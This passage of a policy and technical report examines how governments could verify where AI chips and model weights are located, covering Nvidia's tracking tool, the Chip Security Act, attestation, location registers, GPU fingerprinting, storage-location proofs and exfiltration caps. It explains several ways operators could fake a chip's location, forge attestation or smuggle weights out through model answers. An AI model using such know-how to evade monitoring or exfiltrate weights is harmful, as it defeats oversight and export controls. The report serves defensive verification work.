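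The tool also has a separate location field, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes for version 1.9. The field probably relies partly on signal delay. Before the release, people familiar with the project said the software would use delay to indicate which country a chip was in, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool now combines delay with other technical readings.

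Nvidia's launch post and user guides leave out the details that would show how hard the location is to fake:

- where the landmarks are and who controls them;
- whether the GPU itself signs the timed reply, or the server around it does;
- what signal speed the calculation uses;
- how often the tool has placed a chip in the wrong country during tests.

The second detail may matter most, because the agent runs on the operator's own server and a dishonest operator could write an altered version. Attestation as Nvidia describes it checks the GPU, so it would not necessarily reveal a false report from the server. Voltgrid News relays a warning from Tech Times that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

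For audits, customers can download an inventory report signed by Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *Reports*, a valid signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature will still be valid if the file contains a false location. Reports can also contain accidental errors. An early version of Fleet Intelligence listed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips, which would have confused an auditor trying to match chips to sales records. Nvidia has since fixed the fault, according to its *Fleet Intelligence* release notes for versions up to 1.6.

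### From an option to a condition of sale

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Nvidia announced the new requirement three days before he was due to testify to the Senate about export controls. Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

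Nvidia said that the tool already monitored more than 100,000 data centre GPUs and that it would also keep checking customers' sites after delivery, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Customers can use the tool's records in BIS audits. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not give a start date, list the covered chips or say what would happen to a company that refuses.

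The tool covers less than a quarter as many GPUs as smugglers may have taken into China in two years. Few of those it covers are likely to have been smuggled, because their owners enrolled voluntarily. A mandatory tool could do better if Nvidia compared the serial numbers of the chips it sold to each cloud firm with those of the chips that later reported. A chip that never reported would be a reason to visit the firm.

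Nvidia can pressure customers because they need its chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval to buy GPUs. He also worried that the new US export rules were "vilifying an entire region".

Nvidia sells the chips whose location it is checking. It loses a sale if it turns a customer away, though it also risks tougher export controls if its chips keep reaching China. BIS would have more reason to trust the results if the agency itself, or a company that Nvidia didn't pay, ran the landmarks.

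### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the legislation as introduced covered chips under export control numbers 3A090 and 4A090. These numbers apply to advanced AI chips and computers that contain them.

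The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, quotes its main provisions. Exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The Commerce Department would need to choose only one of about four options, which include ping-based checks and periodic on-site audits or inventories.

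The committee gave the department more time than the original bill did:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Set up the reporting duty | 180 days | 1 year |
| Finish assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Require the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

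If the bill became law in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might therefore not become compulsory until the end of 2030, if at all. Companies replace their chips several times in a decade, so many chips now in use could be obsolete by then.

Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced. An operator that knew the date could bring missing chips back for the day, or remove chips it was not supposed to have. The wording would also allow inventories, which are much weaker evidence if the operator does the counting.

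The March 2026 text sets a stricter reporting duty than the bill as introduced, which required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The newer text would require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had *not* been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. A chip that stopped responding could therefore trigger a report. This would place the burden of proof where India placed it in the Mastercard case.

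According to Transformer, neither location tracking nor the bill requires a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. But the bill's March 2026 text leaves the choice of stronger mechanisms to the Commerce Department, so a foreign buyer might still worry about what the department would add later.

The bill's supporters have tried to attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to add three export control measures aimed at China. Rehman wrote on 18 November that the Chip Security Act was part of the negotiations and that the final text was due in December. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the defence bill, according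 to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Chip Security Act had not yet become law.

### CSET's comparison of tracking methods

In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of how the US government could locate exported chips. Feldgoise explained the results in an interview with Tavenner. They compared five categories of method:

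- physical inspections;
- inspections by mail;
- inspections by video;
- inventory management tools;
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, clues from the surrounding network, and ping-based checks.

Of the methods assessed, only physical inspections and ping-based checks were judged verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The others were not secure enough, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

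Fleet Intelligence has features of both an inventory tool and a ping-based check. It belongs in a category that failed if it mainly passes on what the operator's server reports, but it may belong in one that passed if each GPU sends signed, timed replies to trusted landmarks. Nvidia's public documentation doesn't make clear which of these it does.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each of the two methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than landmarks did, probably because a landmark can test thousands of chips at little extra cost, whereas inspectors have to travel to each site.

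The result strongly supports ping-based checks as a first screen, but it comes from a model rather than a trial. Nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert, so the model uses assumed figures. Using many scenarios reduces the risk that one bad guess decides the result, but it helps less if all the scenarios share a mistake, such as underestimating how easily smugglers could fake a reply.

Feldgoise acknowledged that ping-based checks have "serious limitations". They are imprecise near borders and cannot show who is using a chip. He expected them to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but said it was impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter. CSET wants physical inspections to continue, especially to follow up suspicious readings. It recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

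### Objections from industry and their answers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, and the technology lobby group TechNet wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025. They called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and wanted a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated. Some critics said 180 days was unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design take two or three years.

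Supporters replied that no redesign was necessary. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, pointed to Nvidia documents showing that its processors already contained the key needed to sign location replies. The think tank IAPS estimated that a full system might take as little as six months. The committee's one-year deadline and Nvidia's decision to make its own tool compulsory have further weakened the industry's case. But software that runs on 100,000 cooperative customers' GPUs may not have faced anyone trying to fool it, so the request for a technical review was still reasonable.

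Nvidia also worried about losing foreign customers' trust. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chips (Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features and argued that a kill switch would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). Critics of the bill feared that buyers who distrusted tracked American chips would turn to China's Huawei.

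The technical answer is fairly convincing, because a ping-based check measures distance and does not need access to the customer's data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, contrasts it with the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that had a built-in way for police to read messages. This answer may not satisfy a foreign government that distrusts Washington, since a later update could change any compulsory software from an American company. For now, such a government has limited alternatives, because in 2025 Huawei was still far behind Nvidia in quality and volume.

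The Action Fund responds to privacy concerns by saying that companies would keep location data to themselves unless they found credible evidence of a problem. This describes the original bill better than the March 2026 version, which would require a report even when a check had merely failed to rule out diversion. The March version would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory because it could help verify a future AI treaty. But the record could also reveal where a cloud company's customers work and how fast the company is expanding, so the law would need to limit who could see it.

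Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* raises the harder problem that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what. A GPU in Singapore might be running ordinary services for an American company, or it might be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The November 2026 rule on remote access deals with this by restricting whom a data centre may serve.

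### Locating a chip and locating a model

Even a perfect chip tracker would leave most questions about a model's location unanswered. Suppose Fleet Intelligence correctly reports that a thousand GPUs are in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. They could be running an open Chinese model, a licensed American one or stolen weights. The tool reports how busy each GPU is and how much memory it uses, but different models can produce similar readings. Its integrity check covers the GPU's firmware and configuration, not the model a customer has loaded.

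The weights could also be somewhere the tracker doesn't cover, such as an ordinary disk or chips from Google, Amazon or AMD.

Chip tracking is more useful for showing where a model cannot run at scale. If a country has no suitable chips, nobody there can serve a frontier model to many users, even with a stolen copy of the weights. But that conclusion requires a nearly complete count of the chips, and a small gap in the count matters much more for some purposes than for others. If all 450,000 chips in the smuggling estimate were suitable, they could run about 28,000 copies of Kimi K2 at 16 chips each.

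A government can tolerate missing 16 chips if it is trying to limit how much computing China has for training, but not if it is trying to confine one dangerous model to approved sites, because those 16 chips may be all a thief needs. CSET judged tracking by how well it would help BIS find diverted chips, so its favourable verdict on ping-based checks applies to the first task and is little evidence that they would work for the second.

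Still, an inspector with a reliable map of chips would know which buildings to visit. To learn which model was running there without a visit, the inspector would need a signed statement covering the chip, the software and the weights.

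## Remote attestation and what it says about place

Remote attestation can supply part of what a chip tracker leaves out, because its signed statement can cover a machine's software as well as its identity. Nvidia introduced it for GPUs with its Hopper generation, as part of confidential computing, and kept it for Blackwell. The statement does not include the machine's location, which has to come from another source.

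### Attestation step by step

Suppose that before sending a scan, the hospital in Lyon wants proof that a machine in Frankfurt is genuine and its software is unaltered. The machine has an Intel or AMD processor and one or more Nvidia GPUs. The AI company's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, the protected area that confidential computing provides.

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain how the GPU proves its identity and starts up. A developer's post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, lists the checks that follow. Together they give this sequence:

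1. Each GPU has its own key, which Nvidia fixes in the chip and backs with a certificate.
2. When the GPU starts, it runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. It also measures its software, which means computing a short code that changes if the software changes.
3. The checker sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before, so that the operator can't answer with an old report.
4. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce and the measurements, signed with its key.
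5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. It also checks that the certificates lead back to Nvidia and that Nvidia hasn't revoked them.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with the values Nvidia publishes for that version of the driver and firmware.

If the check fails, the GPU won't run the customer's programs. If every measurement matches, the checker may assume the GPU is in the expected state (*EnclaveX*, 2026). The steps are the same for a single Blackwell GPU as for a Hopper one, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

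The processor produces a similar report on the virtual machine's firmware, operating system and applications. Intel offers a service that checks the processor and the GPUs together (Intel, 2026).

Because the GPU's report doesn't cover the model, the virtual machine needs a program that computes a fingerprint of the weights as it loads them and rejects them if the fingerprint doesn't match an expected value. The processor's report can cover that program. A checker who has read the program's code can then trust that it loaded the right weights.

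Large models need several sets of attestation reports. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, one confidential virtual machine can use at most eight GPUs, so the 16-chip set-up for Kimi K2 would need at least two such machines, with a protected connection between them. When a Hopper machine uses eight GPUs together, the data passing directly between them is not encrypted, but Blackwell does encrypt it.

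### Releasing the key to the weights

A developer can use attestation to control which machines are able to open its weights. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes the general pattern: a machine wants access to something protected, and a verifier checks its evidence against a policy before returning a signed result. For model weights, it could work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted file to the data centre.
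2. The confidential virtual machine starts without the key and sends its reports to a key service.
3. The key service checks the reports and sends the key in a form that only this virtual machine can read.
4. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPUs over an encrypted link.

On Blackwell machines, the weights then stay protected in the processor, on the links and in the GPUs' memory, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The cloud firm's staff can't read the weights, though they can switch the machine off.

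Phala, which sells confidential computing, already runs a key service of this kind. Customers must register their software's measurements on a public blockchain before the service will give the software a key. If they update the software, the measurements change and they have to register again. With such a service, if an engineer in Seattle quietly altered the software serving a model in Frankfurt, the new version couldn't get the key.

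Conditional key release would make a location rule easier to check, because an encrypted copy on a disk in Singapore is harmless as long as the key is kept elsewhere. The key service could also log every machine that received the key, which would help a company keep the EU code's registry of stored weights accurate.

The log is only as reliable as whoever runs the key service. A developer that ran its own key service could give the key to an unlisted machine and leave no record. The developer would probably also keep an unencrypted copy of the model from training, and attestation cannot detect copies outside the protected machine.

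### What the report contains

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything in the result of a GPU check. The current version has 37 fields, which answer questions such as these:

| Question | What the result contains |
|---|---|
| Is the report genuine and new? | Signature check, certificate status, nonce |
| Which chip is it? | Hardware model and a unique ID |
| What software is it running? | Driver and firmware versions, and whether the measurements match |
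| Is it in a safe state? | Whether secure boot and debugging are on |
| How is it connected? | Links to the switches that join GPUs (optional) |
| Where is it? | Nothing |

None of the fields gives a country, a data centre, coordinates or even a network address. A GPU moved from Frankfurt to Shanghai could pass the same check with the same results.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) found that the standard processor reports from Intel's and AMD's confidential machines also identify a genuine chip and its software, but not where the machine is. However, both the GPU and the processor have unique IDs, so a list that matches IDs to places can show the machine's location if the checker trusts whoever keeps the list.

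### A location tag set by the operator

Data residency laws prompted an early attempt to add location to attestation, as Bartock, Scarfone and Feldman (2016) explained in a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST. *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud*, by Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, described a prototype that the agency had built with Intel and other companies.

The prototype stored a location tag in the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can sign statements about the machine. Route Fifty (2013), a news site for state and local government, described the main steps. The server measures its software as it starts, then sends a signed statement that includes codes for the software and the tag. A separate "trust authority" checks the statement and authorises the server. A customer could then restrict its data to servers with the right tag.

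A cloud administrator sets the tag when first installing the server, according to Arcitura's *Geotag*. The tag can be a GPS position or plain text. OpenStack, an open-source project for running clouds, gives "3 rd Floor, Expo Center, Hong Kong" as an example of the text.

The signature proves that nobody has changed the tag, but not that the tag was true. If an administrator tags a server in Virginia as "Frankfurt", the server will pass every check. It will also pass if someone later moves it across a border. The checker therefore has to trust the administrator and everyone who could move the machine. The zones that operators enter in Nvidia's fleet software have the same weakness.

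Tags are still useful to an honest cloud company. Its systems can block a French customer's prompt from going to a server tagged "Virginia", which would prevent some of the accidental breaches that customers with regional inference contracts can't detect. In 2013 the scheme was in limited use, and Route Fifty reported that its complicated workflow needed to be automated before it could be used more widely.

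### A register of machines in known buildings

A register is a list, kept outside the machine, that records where the machine is. Google publishes one for its servers that use Intel's confidential computing technology. Each of these processors has a unique ID, which appears in a certificate accompanying its signed report. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows how a customer can look up the ID. In its example, the register returns "us-central1", one of Google's cloud regions, and the date in February 2026 when Google last renewed the machine's certificates.

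Google also ties the report to the customer's own virtual machine and its zone, so that nobody can substitute a report from another customer's machine. Flashbots, which runs services on confidential machines, has added the register to its checking software, so its users can now tell whether a report comes from a Google data centre or from a machine that could be in someone's home.

This is stronger evidence than the region field in a cloud company's log, because the hardware's signature ties the answer to one processor. But Google still writes the entry, and the date doesn't show that anyone has seen the machine since then. The register covers only processors, so a customer who wants to locate a GPU needs the combined check to show that the GPU is attached to a listed processor.

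Other registers would depend less on a single cloud company:

- Intel engineers have drafted a standard format for signed statements that a machine belongs to a named owner (Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). Any cloud company could use it. It identifies the owner, not the country, so it would need a separate record of which site each machine is in.
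- The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of technology companies, keeps a public list that matches hardware IDs to buildings. Several members check and sign each entry, according to zkVerify (2025), one of the members.
- *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) raises the option of an independent body that certifies where machines are.

An independent certifier would suit a government best, since the certifier's inspectors could visit the building and record the IDs themselves. They would have to return periodically or seal the machines, because an entry is wrong once someone moves the server.

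### Making sure the evidence comes from one machine

A dishonest operator could run the work on a machine in its own building and forward the checker's attestation requests to a compliant machine in a data centre. The checker would then receive genuine evidence about the wrong place. Rezabek and colleagues designed "data center execution assurance" to prevent this.

Their method combines two signatures. One comes from the processor, which Intel vouches for. The other comes from the server's TPM, which the cloud company certifies as being in its data centre. In the stricter version, which they tested on Google's servers, the checks work as follows:

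1. The server measures its own basic software as it starts, and the TPM records the result.
2. The TPM locks a signing key so that it works only while the server is running that approved software.
3. The confidential virtual machine includes a code for this signing key in its own report.
4. The verifier checks that the two reports name the same key, have matching measurements and answer the same nonce.

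Two servers with identical software produce identical measurements, so only the cloud company's certificate for the TPM identifies the specific machine.

Rezabek and colleagues proved mathematically that, under their assumptions, an operator who controls all the server's software can't pass off one machine as another. Their assumptions require the cloud company to certify only machines in its own buildings and not to tamper with them. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a company such as Google would lose more in reputation and business than it could gain by cheating. That is convincing when an AI company rents Google's machines and a hospital wants to check on the AI company, but much less so when the cloud company itself is under suspicion or its government can give it secret orders.

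The method was designed to show that a machine is in a trusted company's data centre, which may not establish which country it is in. The certificates often include the cloud region, but some operators will want to keep that private. Rezabek and colleagues suggest a cryptographic proof that shows the certificate belongs to an approved provider without revealing which one. For a residency rule, the list of approved providers would have to be narrowed to their sites in approved countries.

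### Adding a delay measurement

Measuring signal delay requires the least trust in the operator, provided the chip itself signs the timed reply. A full attestation report may take too long to serve as that reply, but the checker could use the report beforehand to confirm a signing key, then time only a short signed reply.

Rezabek and colleagues prefer their own approach to delay measurements, which network noise makes inaccurate. But the two methods can be combined. If a register lists a server in Frankfurt and a landmark there gets a signed reply in one millisecond, the server is within about 100 km at fibre speed. The register identifies the building. If someone had since moved the server to another continent, the longer delay would show that the entry was out of date.

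This works only while the key stays in the chip. If someone copied the key to a computer in Tokyo, that computer could answer a landmark there while the chip ran in Shanghai.

### When the owner is the one being checked

Researchers with physical access to the machines have extracted attestation keys from some server processors, and anyone with such a key can forge reports.

The manufacturers do not promise to prevent every physical attack. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia's GPUs are meant to resist "basic physical attacks", such as eavesdropping on the connection between the GPU and the CPU, but that "sophisticated physical attacks" are out of scope. Intel and AMD also exclude active tampering with the hardware, according to Rezabek and colleagues.

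This position is reasonable for the product's original purpose. Confidential computing protects a cloud firm's customers from the firm's software, from hackers who break into it and from other customers. The firm has guards and locked doors, and it has little reason to dismantle its own servers to read a hospital's scans. Flashbots also concludes that users of confidential machines have to trust the hosting company.

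A location rule can reverse these roles. If BIS wants to know whether a company has moved its GPUs to China, or if two rival states check each other's data centres, the party under suspicion owns the machines. It can take them apart in private, for months if necessary, and sacrifice a few to learn how to defeat the rest. The building security that protects the hospital from outsiders would then help the owner keep inspectors out.

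A false report would also be hard to notice. If Nvidia learns that a chip's key has leaked, it can revoke the chip's certificate, and a verifier would then reject it. But an owner that kept its forgery secret could go on using it.

Attestation is therefore good evidence about a tenant who rents machines from a trusted cloud company, but weak evidence about a well-resourced owner. An owner that fears losing its market, like the card networks in India, may still decide that forgery isn't worth the risk. If the owner is a state, verifiers would have to rely mostly on inspections and seals on the machines.

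### Recognising a GPU without its key

In a 2026 workshop paper, Tee and Happel propose identifying GPUs by the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between them, rather than by stored keys. They suggest recording a fingerprint of each chip before its sale and checking it again whenever a landmark tests the chip's location.

The test makes different parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter many times. The order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. A number called a seed changes the details of the race, so each seed gives a different fingerprint. The landmark picks a seed it hasn't used before, so the owner can't answer with an old result.

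Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs and ran the test ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of the ten runs to register each chip and the other two to try to recognise it.

| Method | Correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5–100% |

This result is promising because all the GPUs were the same model. Alpay and Alpay also reported 100% accuracy for their fingerprint, but they distinguished two different Nvidia products, which is easier.

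The "100%" still comes from only 24 chips. At the lower end of the confidence interval, there would be 1,500 mistakes among 100,000 chips, and telling chips apart gets harder as their number grows. The test also involved only finding the closest match among the 24 registered chips, whereas a regulator would have to recognise a chip that wasn't registered, such as a decoy left in place of one that a smuggler had taken.

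Tee and Happel list other problems to solve. They don't yet know whether a fingerprint survives years of use, transport or a change in temperature. They also need to establish that nobody can predict a chip's answer without having the chip.

Timing may be the hardest problem in verifying location. Each run of the test took about 2.9 seconds, but the distance calculation depends on milliseconds. If the running time varied by 1%, the 29 milliseconds of uncertainty would add 2,900 km to the possible distance. An owner who made the test run 1% faster could use the time saved to hide a move of 2,900 km.

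Registration would also take time. Checking a chip weekly for five years would use 260 seeds. At eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, that means about an hour and 40 minutes of testing per chip before sale. This is reasonable for a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, but the testing would have to happen before the chip left trusted hands, so it would be too late to register most chips already in use.

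A fingerprint can replace a key only for identifying the chip. It doesn't sign anything about the software, so even a perfect fingerprint would leave a regulator unsure which model the chip was running.

### Proving that a device is in an allowed area

A more ambitious proposal is to build new hardware that protects its key from its owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip, or a group of them, in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that checks what goes in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

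Such a device could prove that it was in a permitted area without revealing where:

1. The device contacts a trusted landmark, possibly without identifying itself.
2. It measures the round-trip time and works out how far away it could be.
3. It signs a statement that it is in an allowed area, and sends the regulator only that.

Interfering with the signals could only make the device seem further from the landmark than it is. The landmark would have to sign its replies too, or the device's owner could set up a false landmark nearby. If the landmark does the timing instead, the device can add a delay so that the result only just confirms that it is within the permitted region.

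Telling regulators only a chip's general location answers one objection to chip tracking, that a central record of locations could expose a cloud company's customers and plans. A regulator would learn that a chip was in the EU, for example, but not that it was in Frankfurt.

Petrie and colleagues also describe a stricter option, in which a chip works only in a restricted mode unless it can show it is near a trusted landmark. This would make smuggled chips less useful, but it would also give whoever controls the landmarks power over other countries' data centres. China accused Nvidia of building this kind of control into its H20 chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices could instead be set up only to verify claims, with no compulsory updates.

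The same hardware could control weights more tightly than today's key services. Each device would encrypt the weights before sending them, so that only other approved devices could decrypt them, and would log each transfer. The encryption and logs could support the claim that a model's weights had only ever gone to a particular set of machines, which is close to the exclusivity that ordinary attestation can't prove.

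No current Nvidia chip offers this. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of hardware and policy researchers, also lists resistance to tampering by states as an open problem. Rival governments would have to trust the factory as well as the design, since a hidden flaw could let one of them forge statements.

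The claim about transfers would also hold only for weights that had been inside such devices since training. Developers trained today's models on ordinary machines, and moving the weights into such a device now cannot show whether someone copied them earlier.

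## Proving where a file is stored, and the problem of copies

Signal delay and attestation are ways to check on a machine. Cloud customers also wanted to check on their files, and from about 2011 researchers combined delay measurements with tests of whether a provider still holds a file.

### Timing access to a file

Suppose a developer says it keeps a model's weights in a data centre near Oslo. An inspector could download the whole file to check, but that would be slow and would create another copy. A storage test needs only a short exchange:

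1. The file's owner divides it into blocks, computes a code for each block and publishes the information needed to check them.
2. The verifier picks some blocks at random.
3. The data centre reads those blocks and returns a short answer that it can compute only from them.
4. The verifier checks the answer and how long it took.

If the data centre holds only 90% of the file, the chance that 100 random blocks all fall in that part is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If it holds 99%, the chance is 37%. Owners therefore first add redundant data to the file, so they can rebuild it even if a small part is missing.

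The distance calculation is the same as for a chip, so time spent reading the disk makes the result less precise. If the weights were really in Singapore, a server in Oslo would have to fetch the blocks from about 10,000 km away, which takes at least 100 milliseconds in fibre.

### Tests on cloud storage

*Do You Know Where Your Cloud Files Are?* (Benson, Dowsley and Shacham, 2011) considers customers who want copies in several data centres to protect against power cuts and natural disasters. Existing tests could show that a file was available, but not that it was stored in more than one building. *Proofs of Data Residency* mentions this work and a similar attempt by Gondree and Peterson, but concludes that noisy networks still make accurate and reliable results difficult. Its own test has the more modest aim of proving that a file is on a given server's local drives.

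Maram, Bentov and colleagues (2021), in *GoAT*, wanted a test that would work on less trustworthy companies. Benson and her colleagues had assumed that they knew where the provider's data centres were and that its connections were no faster than normal. *GoAT* allows for a cheat whose signals travel at full fibre speed. It also uses existing internet servers as landmarks, provided they give out signed timestamps:

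1. The storage company asks a landmark for the time and receives a signed reply.
2. The signature determines which blocks the company must read, so it can't know them in advance.
3. The company combines those blocks into a short code and sends it to the landmark.
4. The landmark returns a second signed timestamp, which also covers the code.

If the two times are close enough, the file must be near the landmark, and anyone can check the signatures later. Maram and colleagues tried this with Amazon servers in Virginia and London and ten landmarks, including university websites. These are some of the results:

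| Landmark | Distance from the Amazon server | The file must be within |
|---|---|---|
| Chainpoint time server | 46 km | 1,187 km |
| Google time server | 115 km | 1,395 km |
| University of Nottingham | 175 km | 2,082 km |
| University of Edinburgh | 534 km | 3,224 km |
| int08h time server | 1,583 km | 5,798 km |

The first result shows why the circles are so large. The test allowed 11.9 milliseconds between the two timestamps. The 46 km trip accounted for only 1.4 milliseconds, and the rest was for starting the connection, processing the messages and reading the file. A cheat with very fast equipment could use nearly all that time for travel, and in 11.9 milliseconds a signal in fibre can go almost 1,190 km and back. Toronto is well within that distance of Virginia, so this test could not even prove that the file was in the United States.

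Maram and colleagues chose cautious settings and expected stricter ones to improve accuracy. The published version, *GoAT* (2024), gives 500 km as the smallest radius. A circle with that radius around Oslo still includes Stockholm and Copenhagen.

The trial lasted ten days in Virginia and seven in London, with a test every half hour. Only one landmark failed to confirm an honest server's location, and it failed in 4 of 525 attempts. This is good evidence that the test seldom rejects an honest company, but the trial did not include anyone trying to cheat. The largest file in the speed tests was 256 gigabytes, about a quarter the size of a trillion-parameter model's weights at one byte per parameter.

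### Why the assumptions don't suit weights

In GoAT, the storage company decides when to run the test within each half hour. It could therefore download the whole file from abroad, pass the test and then delete the file. Maram and colleagues assume it won't, because that would lose money. At Amazon's 2021 prices, storing a terabyte earned about $0.02 per half hour, while transferring a terabyte cost $20 to $100.

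That argument is sensible for a company paid to store other people's files, but it fails for a frontier model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the cost of training one at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a $100 transfer fee would hardly deter a developer with something to hide. A verifier could instead choose the time of each test, but it would then need its own network of landmarks.

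GoAT also assumes that the file's owner is honest and only the storage company might cheat. With model weights, the developer is often both the owner and the party under suspicion. It could register a terabyte of meaningless numbers, store them near Oslo and pass every test while keeping the real weights elsewhere. An inspector would first have to confirm that the registered file is the model the developer runs.

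### A second copy leaves the result unchanged

Even a perfect storage test can show only that a copy of a file is at a given location, so it can't rule out copies elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes.

The developer near Oslo could therefore send two complete copies to Singapore in the half hour between tests. More frequent tests wouldn't help, because the original would still be in Norway.

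Some storage networks use a related test, called a proof of replication, to show that a company keeps several separate copies of a file. The test proves that at least a certain number of copies exist, but checking compliance with a rule against exporting weights requires proof that no extra copies exist. Maram and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limit. It suits laws that require a local copy, but verifying compliance with laws that ban transfers would also need trusted hardware.

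Searching other data centres for the file would not rule out copies either. Someone can change a few weights without noticeably affecting the model, and the altered file will no longer match the registered fingerprint.

### Keeping the weights at a few sites

Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way for a foreign government to know about every running copy of a model is to confine the weights to a few monitored sites. They rate the feasibility as medium and expect development to take one to five years, but warn that security against the most capable states could take many years.

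*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what such security might involve. The draft, written with help from security staff at AI companies, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building and with no direct network link to another enclave. Anyone entering without an escort would need the highest level of vetting, and nobody could work there alone. The draft is an untested plan that aims to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029.

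The standard mainly protects a developer from spies, thieves and disloyal employees, but a treaty partner would also need protection from the developer and its government. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries could work on the security together, which would require a government to let foreign experts study its most sensitive AI sites.

Confinement would also have to begin before the weights exist. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that so many teams work on a large model that many people end up with access to its weights.

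Confinement would be hard for a company that sells regional inference, but Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer that uses its best model internally to automate AI research. That developer could manage with one or two sites, although the draft acknowledges that training across several sites might become infeasible.

### Limiting what can leave

A site can also cap the speed of its outgoing connections. The withdrawn US rule on weights included a version of this, and the SL5 draft would enforce the cap in hardware, so it would work even if nobody noticed an attempted theft. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the answers the site needs to send out.

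A thief who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence in which a separate, trusted server reruns the model on the same request and checks whether the model would plausibly have produced that answer. The paper estimates that, for a one-terabyte model on a busy service, this would increase the time needed to steal the weights from about one day to more than 200 days.

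Their experiments used models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, so the figure for a much larger model is a projection. A thief could also shorten the 200 days to 100 by compressing the weights to half their size. Rinberg and colleagues argue that a leak that takes months or years may be worthless because the model will be out of date by then. That argument is reasonable for a trade secret, but a model that can help someone make weapons stays dangerous after a better one comes out.

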